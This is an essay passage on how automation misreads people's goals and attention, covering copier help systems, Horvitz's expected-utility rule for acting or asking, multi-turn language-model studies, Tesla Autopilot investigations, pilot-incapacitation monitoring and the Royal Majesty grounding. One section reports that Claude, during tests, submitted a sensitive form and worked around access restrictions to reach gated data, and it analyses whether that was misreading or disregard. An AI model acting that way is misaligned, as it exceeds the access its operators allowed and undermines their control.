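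|---|---|---|---|
| One user reads the instruction aloud. The other struggles with a latch until they work out that the whole unit lifts. | The document handler goes up. | A new screen | The users now need to place the document and close the cover. |
| They wonder what a "registration guide" is and settle on a line beside the glass. They look for the document cover in the wrong place, then find it. | The cover closes. | A new screen | The document is in place, so the users can start printing. |

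The copier then detected one more event, the selection of "Start". Anyone watching the tape could tell what the two users were trying to do, because they talked about it and pointed at things. The copier received only the results of a few of their actions. Suchman compared this to seeing their behaviour through a key-hole.

This session went well, but the same arrangement lets errors through. Suppose a user misunderstands how to place the original, which the copier cannot check, and then closes the cover. The copier shows the next screen as if every step had been done correctly. Because that screen appears only after a correct action, the user has good reason to believe, wrongly, that it confirms everything the previous screen asked for, including the placement of the original.

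The help system could also seem more perceptive than it was. It started each check at the last step of a procedure and worked backwards to the first condition that was not yet met. Someone repeating a job was therefore not shown instructions for completed steps, even though the program had no record that the job was a repeat.

People can catch such errors from details in each other's replies, which the copier could not do. In a consultation Suchman quotes, a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that his feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. His reply has the form of an answer, but the remark about his feet shows that he doesn't know the word, so the doctor explains it. If the patient had only said "no", the doctor would have had as little evidence of the misunderstanding as the copier did.

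Suchman studied a single machine and chose tasks she knew gave new users trouble, so her work provides no estimate of how often such systems go wrong. She could tell from the tape what users were trying to do, but the copier could not because it did not receive the same evidence. This makes it less likely that such failures happen because users' purposes are too vague for anybody to recover.

### Inferring a goal under uncertainty

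Designers can give a machine more evidence or have it infer more from the evidence it gets. The MD-11 used inference to identify its pilots' intentions, but only in certain phases of flight, presumably because procedures leave few plausible goals in those phases. The US military's Pilot's Associate programmes, which began in the 1980s and later included a version for helicopters, were more ambitious. They aimed to build software that would follow a crew's actions, infer the plan behind them, and choose information and assistance to match.

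Software that infers a pilot's plan is appealing because a pilot in combat has no time to answer questions about what they want to do. But the pilot also has more possible goals than an office worker at a copier, and can change them within seconds. If the software infers the wrong plan, it may display the wrong information when the pilot has the least time to look for the right information.

The photocopier could not represent doubt about what the user was doing. It interpreted a given button press at a given step in only one way. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed that a program should estimate how likely it is that the user has a particular goal, and use that estimate to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz demonstrated this with LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut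 estimated from the text the probability that the user wanted to check their calendar or schedule an appointment. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

Call that probability *p*. Each option has one value if the user has the goal and another if he does not, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

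Expected utility = *p* × (value if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value if he does not)

The program chooses the option with the highest expected value. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if he doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 1 if he doesn't want it and 0.5 if he does, since he can still open it himself. Asking is worth 0.9 either way, because the question is a small interruption.

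| Probability that he wants the calendar | Open it | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.525 | Open it |

The best choice changes where two options are equally good. Doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.5*p*, which equals the value of asking, 0.9, when *p* is 20 percent. Opening the calendar is worth *p*, which equals 0.9 when *p* is 90 percent. With these values, LookOut should stay silent below 20 percent, ask between 20 and 90 percent, and open the calendar above 90 percent.

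The thresholds depend on the circumstances. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar may not cover anything important. If this raises the value of opening it by mistake from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for acting falls from 90 to 80 percent. If the other values stay as they were originally but the user is so busy that a question is worth only 0.6, asking is never the best choice. The program should then open the calendar when *p* is above two thirds and otherwise do nothing, even though it will guess wrong more often than if it asked.

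Horvitz also wanted wrong guesses to cause little trouble. If LookOut could not identify a day and time in a message, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Users could dismiss an offer by saying "no" or "go away", start the service if it had not made an offer, or set their own thresholds. Horvitz collected data from several users on how long to wait before making an offer, but reported no test of how often LookOut inferred the right goal. The rule is only as good as the probability and values that go into it, so it does not protect users when the program assigns a high probability to the wrong goal.

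When the lever moved, the A300's autopilot in effect set the probability that the crew wanted a go-around to 100 percent and left it there. An estimate that took account of the crew's pushing would have fallen quickly. It is less obvious what the autopilot should have done then, because a question takes time to hear and answer, and the crew was already close to the ground. The nearest equivalent to asking might have been to sound an alarm about the conflict, or to disconnect with a warning.

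### Requests that arrive in pieces

The key-hole problem can remain even when people can type what they want to an AI assistant, because they often leave out part of what they mean and supply it later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models, the programs behind such assistants, cope with this. They divided each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. A program simulating the user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

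In one of the problems, the assistant has to work out how long a boy called Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. If it has been told only that he makes 20 an hour, the answer is three hours. A later message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and the answer becomes five hours. An assistant that has already answered "three hours" has to detect that its earlier reading of the problem was incomplete and start again.

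Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90 percent when models received the complete instruction at once to 65 percent when they received it in pieces. Every model did worse on every task, even though models could attempt several answers and a conversation counted as a success as soon as one was correct. In a smaller experiment with two models, performance fell even when the instruction was split into only two pieces.

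To check whether the rewording was to blame, Laban and colleagues also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. The models then achieved about 95 percent of their original performance, so they could evidently do the tasks and understand the pieces, but had trouble when the pieces arrived over several turns. Their performance over several turns was also more erratic. Across ten runs of each conversation, a model's score in its best runs fell by only 16 percent on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

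Laban and colleagues attributed much of the trouble to models answering too early. A model would fill the gaps in an incomplete request with assumptions, propose a full solution, and then rely on that solution when new information arrived. As at Nagoya, the automation committed early to one goal and misinterpreted everything that followed because of it. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Their answers were a third longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

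The problem persisted in newer models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks but presented the pieces in a logical order, whereas Laban's team had shuffled them. GPT-5.2 averaged more than 90 percent with complete instructions and 48.5 percent when the instructions came in pieces. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7 to 60.8 percent. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, and these results do not show how well those perform when instructions come in pieces.

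Liu and colleagues argue that bigger models cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify what this particular user wants. The model instead guesses what an average user would want, and further training only improves that guess. This argument is convincing for the early turns, when nobody could know about the melting snowballs, but less so for the end of the conversation, when the simulated user has supplied everything needed to solve the task.

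They also tested a remedy in which a second language model, a "mediator", read the conversation and rewrote it as one complete request before the assistant answered. The mediator also received a few general rules drawn from earlier failures, such as to collect facts from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6 percent and DeepSeek's to 81.9 percent, recovering more than half of what each had lost. The rules contained no facts about the new requests, so the mediator must have found the missing facts in the conversation. Laban and colleagues got a similar result when the simulated user repeated all the pieces of the request in a final message, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 percent.

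The assistants therefore misread requests in two ways. Sometimes the user had not yet said what mattered, and the assistant could have learned it only by asking. At other times the user had said it, but the assistant relied too much on its earlier guess. Better models could reduce the second kind of error even if Liu and colleagues are right about the first.

The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Laban and colleagues think their tests understate it, because real users may never supply the missing facts or may wander off the subject. But the tests may also overstate it. As Liu and colleagues point out, the simulated user did not object when the assistant assumed something false, whereas a real person who sees a wrong answer will often say so.

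### How seldom assistants ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines how often people have to object in real conversations with OpenAI's models, drawn from two collections, WildChat and Bing Chat. It compares these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels on a sample.

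Users of the AI assistants directly corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns, compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant. WildChat users with several sessions retried a request from the previous half hour in about one session in ten. Users' turns on WildChat dealt with a misunderstanding 12 percent of the time at the start of a conversation, but 30 percent of the time if the previous turn had also dealt with one. The first misunderstanding may not have caused the next, because a difficult request could produce both.

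The paper's best-known finding is that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. This compares two different roles, since users asked about the assistant's output in 6 percent of their turns and the assistant asked about the user's request in 2 percent. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2 percent of their turns, so the low rate alone does not prove that AI assistants ask too little. The difference in corrections is better evidence, but Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the collections make direct comparison difficult.

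Human and AI assistants differed more in what they did instead of asking questions. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. A long answer can cover several possible meanings of a vague request, so it partly replaces asking the user what they meant. But the user then has to find the relevant part, and the rest may include assumptions they never made.

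Shaikh and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from about 1,740 real opening requests. Some called for a clarifying or follow-up question and others for a plain answer. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, behaved correctly about 96 percent of the time when no question was needed and about 2 percent when one was. The answer key is open to dispute, however. The researchers selected the requests with a program that predicted from the opening message alone whether the user would run into trouble, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. They kept the cases in which it had been both confident and right, but one request labeled as needing clarification was still "What causes tailbone pain?", and a general answer to that seems reasonable.

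Horvitz was a member of this team, and in terms of his rule, the models behaved as if a question were almost never worth the interruption. Liu and colleagues think that training encourages this, because it rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones, and because users expect something useful at once. Answering without asking may be sensible for a question about snowballs, since the user can see a wrong answer and correct it. But when an AI agent sends emails or buys things on the user's behalf, the user may not discover a misreading until after a message has gone out. By Horvitz's reasoning, the agent should therefore sometimes ask when a chatbot with the same confidence could just answer.

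### Misreading a request and disregarding it

In all these cases, the machine's representation of what the person wanted was wrong or missing. A machine could also represent the person's wish correctly and act against it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent not to change a file. If the agent confuses it with a similarly named file, it has misread the instruction. If it identifies the file, records the instruction accurately in its notes and changes the file anyway, it has disregarded the instruction. The user sees the same altered file in both cases, but a clarifying question would have helped only in the first. The A300's autopilot could not have disregarded its crew in this sense, because it had no representation of their wish to land.

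Real incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes things the company's AI model, Claude, did during tests and internal work that nobody had intended. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic found that the cases it had identified had minimal impact on the outside world.

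Claude may have submitted the form because it misread the task as including submission. Getting around the restrictions looks more like disregard, since Claude had to register an obstacle to work around it, but it may not have recognized the obstacle as a prohibition. An agent looking for a document could use the same workaround on a blocked page whether it took the block for a technical fault or recognized a deliberate limit and ignored it. The word "unintended" describes what the people wanted and leaves open how the model understood their wishes.

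Researchers could narrow this down by giving an agent the same task twice, once with only the technical barrier and once with an explicit rule against going around it. If the workarounds stopped in the second version, misreading would be the better explanation. If the agent repeated the rule correctly just before breaking it, misreading would be much harder to defend as an explanation. When it repeats the rule matters, because an agent might state a rule accurately at the start of a long task and lose track of it many steps later, as the models in Laban's conversations did with facts they had received.

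## Automation that misjudges the person's attention and ability

A car's automation can follow exactly the route its driver wants and still be based on a wrong assumption about what he is able to do. It may stay in the lane and keep its distance from the traffic ahead, but leave the rest of the driving to him when he has fallen asleep. His goal has not changed, but he can no longer do his part of the driving.

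Most automation measures little or nothing about its operator's condition. Designers assume that a driver is watching the road or, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, that a pilot will recognise a failure and respond within a few seconds. When designers do measure something, they usually choose a proxy, a quantity that is easy to record and tends to accompany the one that matters.

Partly automated cars also depend on an assumption about training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that drivers often acquire the automation only because they bought a newer car. Sometimes the automation changes through a software update that comes with written notes, and drivers don't have to pass an exam before using it. Airline pilots have to qualify on each type of aircraft, yet Sarter and Woods found large gaps in what such pilots knew.

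### Steering force as a stand-in for attention

Many partly automated cars check on the driver through the steering column, where a sensor measures torque, the twisting force of his hands on the wheel. If it registers none for a while, the car displays a reminder and then adds a sound. Since torque and attention can each be present or absent, there are four possible cases:

| | The sensor registers torque | The sensor registers no torque |
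|---|---|---|
| **The driver is attentive** | The car correctly stays silent. | False alarm: the driver is watching a straight road with his hands resting lightly on the wheel, and the car warns him anyway. |
| **The driver is inattentive** | Missed case: the driver holds the wheel with one hand and reads a message in the other, and the car stays silent. | The car correctly warns him. |

A false alarm annoys the driver and may lead him to take warnings less seriously. A missed case is more dangerous, partly because the silence can mislead him. Like the users of Suchman's photocopier, he has some reason to think that all is well.

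Even a correct warning may not restore the driver's attention, because the system responds to torque and he can end the warning by tugging at the wheel without looking up from his phone.

### The Autopilot investigation

The largest body of evidence on such failures concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviews 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The total overstates Autopilot's role, since in 377 cases NHTSA blamed another vehicle, found that Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully engaged, or could not reach a conclusion.

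In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
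| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 155 metres in five seconds, which is more than it needs to stop on a dry road. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver, so they were missed cases as defined in the table above.

The car treated a light pull on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, but a stronger pull as a decision to take over, which switched off the automatic steering and left the cruise control on. NHTSA analysed 55 crashes in which drivers appeared to have switched off the steering this way without meaning to or without noticing. In 43 of them, the crash followed within five seconds. A driver in this position has made a mode error, because he expects the car to steer and it no longer does. The system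 has also misjudged him by treating an accidental pull as proof that he was ready to steer.

Tesla's Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering while the driver steered and then resumed it. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with automation that drivers could use in a wide range of conditions.

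The investigation covered only crashes, so it can't show how often drivers using Autopilot were inattentive, or whether they crashed more than other drivers. Tesla also didn't learn of every crash. Its cars mostly reported those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. But the visibility times, which don't depend on a crash rate, are good evidence that many of the drivers in these crashes weren't watching and that the monitoring had failed to detect it.

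### The recall of December 2023

Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US and changed their software remotely. According to Kahn and colleagues, the update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the automatic steering on and off, and added checks when the driver engaged it. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention could lose access to the feature. The update included no training, and drivers did not have to read its written summary.

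A more prominent alert helps only after the car has detected a problem, and the drivers in the investigation had passed the car's checks. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate, in which it listed 20 crashes of the kinds it had already identified. The update could still have prevented other crashes in so large a fleet, so these 20 do not show that it achieved nothing.

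### What a camera can and cannot detect

A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention. Software estimates where the driver's head is pointing or, in better systems, where the eyes are looking, and the car warns the driver if he looks away for too long. This catches a driver who holds the wheel while reading a message in his lap, but only if the camera tracks his eyes and not just his head, as in Norman's Lexus.

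Gaze is still only a proxy for attention. A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about an argument at home, and drivers sometimes fail to react to things they have looked at directly. The camera records the same gaze direction as when the driver is concentrating. It can also be wrong about what he is looking at. Investigators of the two BlueCruise crashes found that such systems could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one holding a phone up in front of his face, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*.

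A driver who is paying attention may also be unable to respond in time. The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver failed to respond because of alcohol. Another car had swerved around the same stopped vehicles moments earlier, so the hazard was visible. The NTSB recommended better detection of distraction, but even a system that detected every distracted driver could miss a drunk driver who faces the road as the camera requires and reacts too late.

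The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, sets criteria for these systems in *Partial automation safeguards*. To earn the top rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and the position of his hands. If the two checks miss different drivers, using both misses fewer than using either alone, but a driver who daydreams with his eyes forward and his hands on the wheel still passes both.

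In the institute's initial ratings in March 2024, only one of the 14 systems tested was rated "acceptable", the second-best grade, according to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. The ratings measure a car's safeguards, not its crash record. The institute also says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

### Newer investigations of Tesla

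Tesla's more ambitious system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2025, US regulators began investigating 58 incidents in which cars using the system reportedly broke traffic laws (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). More than a dozen of the incidents led to crashes or fires, and nearly two dozen people were injured.

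In 2026 the regulator also moved an older investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars, to a stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation began with crashes in which the system had not alerted drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Without an alert, the driver has to notice the danger himself. Relying on him to do so may be reasonable if he is watching as instructed, but the assumption that drivers would keep watching had already proved wrong with Autopilot.

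In June 2026, a Tesla going more than 70 miles an hour left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame for the speed. But a design that always lets the accelerator override the software assumes that the driver is pressing it on purpose and is fit to drive. Someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake, or who has a seizure, can press it just as hard.

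Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, write that federal filings list three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving reported as engaged. The public records are redacted, and knowing that a system was engaged doesn't establish what the driver was doing, whether the car had warned him, or whether he had time to respond. Without those facts, we can't tell whether the driver or the automation misjudged the other.

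### Shifting work as the person's condition changes

The cars described so far mainly warn an inattentive driver. Adaptive automation instead moves work between the person and the machine. In the version researchers have studied most, sensors record signals such as heart rate or brain activity, and a program uses them to classify the operator's workload. The machine takes over a task when the workload is high and hands it back when the workload is low. This is another control loop of the kind Norman described, designed to keep the operator's workload within limits.

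Handing work back to people can help because they tend to check automation less after it has run reliably. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes an experiment in which people tracked a target and managed fuel in a simulated flight while automation watched the engines. All groups were poor at spotting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then watched the engines themselves for ten minutes, and after the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures.

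Temporarily returning the task to people improved their monitoring, whether the program did this for everyone at a fixed time or only for those who had been monitoring badly. A simple schedule might therefore achieve much of the benefit without measuring each person's performance. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it did not test whether the improvement would last through weeks of routine work.

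Wilson and Russell (2007) provided better evidence for measuring workload in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. Their participants supervised simulated drones while a neural network used physiological signals to detect when their workload was high. Help at those times improved performance more than help at random times. The help also worked better when the researchers set the difficulty level for each person than when they used a group average.

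The signals used to estimate a person's workload vary from day to day. Christensen, Estepp and colleagues (2012) recorded brain activity from trained participants on five days within a month. Programs that had learned to classify workload on one day did significantly worse on another, although adjustments to the method recovered much of the loss. A practical system would probably need regular recalibration, and if it misjudged workload, it could give extra work to someone already overloaded.

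Systems already in service use a much cruder trigger. According to *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), some expensive cars stop if the driver has not touched the controls for a set time. Garmin sells a system for small aircraft that can divert to the nearest airport and land if the pilot stops interacting with it. Both systems need to detect only whether the person is still doing anything, not how busy he is.

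### Could a machine replace the second pilot's watchfulness?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using such monitoring to let one pilot fly the cruise phase of long flights alone while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. A machine would have to detect if the pilot flying fell asleep or became incapacitated, wake the other pilot, and keep the aircraft safe in the meantime.

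The standard for comparison is a human colleague. In a simulator study from 1971, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. A colleague can also ask a question and judge the answer. Roelen and colleagues reviewed the possible substitutes and found none that could detect every kind of incapacitation:

| Method | What it registers | Why it can fail |
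|---|---|---|
| Heart sensor | Heart rate and its variation | Talking or moving disturbs chest electrodes, and wrist sensors are less accurate. |
| Eye camera | Closed eyes, blinking and gaze | Sunglasses, changing light and drooping eyelids affect the reading. |
| Brain electrodes | Electrical activity in the brain | Many take a long time to fit, and electromagnetic fields interfere with them. |
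| Activity monitor | Use of switches and controls | A healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long periods of a cruise. |

Boeing offers an activity monitor, which displays a message if the crew has not touched certain controls for a set time. Researchers tried a similar device with 28 pilots on 28 flights and found that control inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue. Crews normally make few control inputs during cruise, so the monitor has to wait a long time before inactivity suggests anything unusual.

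How accurate the machine must be depends on what counts as incapacitation. Roelen and colleagues argue that certification rules should treat a failure to detect it as a "major" failure, which may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If one reads this as a limit on missed cases, then:

Share of cases the monitor may miss = permitted missed cases per hour ÷ all cases per hour

Pilots become medically incapacitated up to 0.45 times per million flight hours. At that rate, a monitor meant to detect incapacitation could miss every case and still stay within the limit of about 10 missed cases per million flight hours. But European pilots in a survey reported taking control because of a colleague's subtle incapacitation about 600 times per million flight hours on average. At that higher rate, the monitor could miss only one case in 60.

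The survey figure is probably too high. The survey's 6,300 respondents chose to take part, pilot unions helped to distribute it, and a few very large answers raised the average. Yet even at a tenth of that rate, the monitor could miss at most one case in six. Whether to count exhaustion therefore matters a great deal, and there are good reasons to count it. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment they had seen, 39 percent mentioned fatigue, and many had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so.

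Flying alone could make this worse. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a simulator experiment for the same project in which 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period. Several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. Few people took part, so the percentage is only rough.

Detecting the problem would not immediately provide a pilot who is fit to take over. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and they judge their own recovery poorly. The proposed procedure would keep the woken pilot away from the controls for a fixed period, but pilots in the simulator found this hard to follow, especially when that pilot was the captain. The wait would also be far too long in an emergency such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, when a pilot may have only 15 seconds to put on an oxygen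 mask.

Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a single-pilot period. But the fire began after the resting pilot was awake and in the cockpit, so the experiment didn't test the minutes before that, which are the most difficult.

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main obstacles they named were grogginess after waking, the loss of a colleague's cross-checks and the difficulty of detecting incapacitation. Manufacturers had not given them details of systems in development, so their conclusion applies only to the technology they could examine and does not rule out a better monitor. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew flights from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

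### Objections to being monitored

Better monitoring usually requires collecting more data about the person. Roelen and colleagues warn that European data-protection law, national rules on medical confidentiality and pilots' refusal may all prevent the monitoring of vital signs. Pilots have reason to refuse, because a medical finding can end their careers. Their report estimates that aviation medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots conceal them for fear of losing their licence.

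One way to make driver monitoring less intrusive is to record no more than the task requires. A car could process the camera's images on board, warn the driver and delete them. But investigators need data after a crash. The NTSB wants partly automated cars to record crash data, and without some record of the driver's behaviour nobody can check whether the monitoring worked. Keeping only the last seconds before a crash would be a reasonable compromise.

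People also learn to pass attention checks without paying attention. Many trains have a "dead man's switch" that the driver must operate regularly to keep the brakes off. Drivers can come to press it automatically, without attending to anything else. The switch can also fail to detect an incapacitated driver. Roelen and colleagues cite the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, in which a foot pedal stayed activated although the driver was incapacitated. Having a person do the check doesn't fully solve the problem. Zon and Roelen expect that the check would lose much of its value if cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes with the same list of questions. Less predictable checks would be harder to answer from habit, but they would also interrupt people more.

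False alarms are difficult to avoid without delaying detection. A sensor set to react to faint signs of sleep will often warn people who are awake, but if designers require strong signs, Roelen and colleagues note, a pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before the system can reliably report it. Designers can make the first response mild, much as Horvitz proposed for uncertain guesses about a user's goal, and save the loud alarm for someone who does not react. Boeing's monitor starts with a displayed message and stays off below 20,000 feet and during climbs, when pilots are usually busy.

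Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Drivers are more inclined to take an active role if their car lets them steer alongside the automation, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. People who choose such cars may be more engaged to begin with, so the design may not explain all of the difference. Shared steering would also give the car better evidence of the driver's attention, because steering around a pothole shows attention more reliably than tugging the wheel to silence a warning.

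## Overreliance on automation

A driver who tugs the wheel only to silence a warning has usually stopped watching the road because the car has been driving well. Even people who know the car's limits stop watching. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot shortly before the first fatal US crash involving it, in 2016. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which he praised the system and admitted missing his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, though he added that this was "not a recommended use".

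Relying on automation can be reasonable, since an autopilot that needed as much attention as flying by hand would be of little use. Whether an operator relies on it too much depends on how often the machine fails and how serious a failure would be, so it can't be judged from the operator's behavior alone.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking automation less often than the situation warrants. Automation bias means basing a decision on automated advice, or on the absence of such advice, instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself.

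Suppose a doctor uses a prescribing program that warns her about dangerous combinations of drugs. She is complacent if she never checks that the program has the patient's current list of medicines. If the program misses a dangerous combination and she prescribes it because no warning appeared, she makes what psychologists call an error of omission. If the program wrongly recommends a different drug and she prescribes it, she makes an error of commission.

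*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak and strong forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking contrary evidence within reach. In the strong form, the person has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway. For example, a doctor shows weak bias if she prescribes the recommended drug without opening the patient's record, and strong bias if she prescribes it after reading there that the patient is allergic to it. A clearer record might help in the first case but probably not in the second, since the doctor already knows about the allergy.

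Automation bias and complacency overlap, but they seem to arise under somewhat different conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues think weak bias closely resembles complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Automation bias also affects people with only one task, such as reading scans for signs of cancer, according to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that Jovchevski and colleagues cite.

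People can follow bad advice without being biased in this sense. An operator with an impossible workload has no time to check the contrary evidence. Other people follow a machine to protect themselves. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents preferred to use risk-assessment tools they did not consider particularly reliable, because the tools reduced the professional risk of their decisions. An observer who counted only how often they followed the advice would mistake this for trust.

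### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 34 hours later it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes. It also cites poor training, design faults in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

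The autopilot steered along a programmed route and took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which gradually pushed the ship west while the map on the bridge still showed it on its route.

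The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's, and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's coordinates from the same screen every hour, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for that mark. Its designers had expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send no usable position at all. As a result, the map displayed the estimated position exactly as it had displayed satellite fixes.

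The officers' mental model of a GPS failure made them trust the map more. When the GPS had failed before, the radar map had jumped about and an alarm had usually sounded, so a steady map and a silent alarm suggested that all was well. But the alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and sounded only if the two were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know about this limitation.

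The officers had other ways to check the ship's position. The master required them to plot it on a paper chart every hour, but they plotted the GPS coordinates, so the chart repeated the error. The ship also carried Loran-C, which calculated position using radio stations on land and was correct where the ship grounded. Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth alarm was still set to zero, its harbour setting. At its usual setting of three metres, it could have alerted the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

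On the last evening, the crew came across several signs that the ship was off course:

1. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. Glare from the sun kept him from seeing it directly, but the GPS showed the ship on course, so he was not concerned.
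2. At about 8:30 p.m., lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer, who had taken over the watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
3. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.
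4. Shortly after 10:10 p.m., a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The ship passed through it and ran aground at 10:25.

Missing the letters on the GPS screen fits the weak form of automation bias, because the evidence was available but nobody noticed it. The second officer's behaviour comes closer to the strong form, since the lookouts told him what they saw, though he may not have recognised the lights as evidence against the GPS. He did notice that the buoy was missing, but to explain this he assumed that the radar was wrong and the GPS was right.

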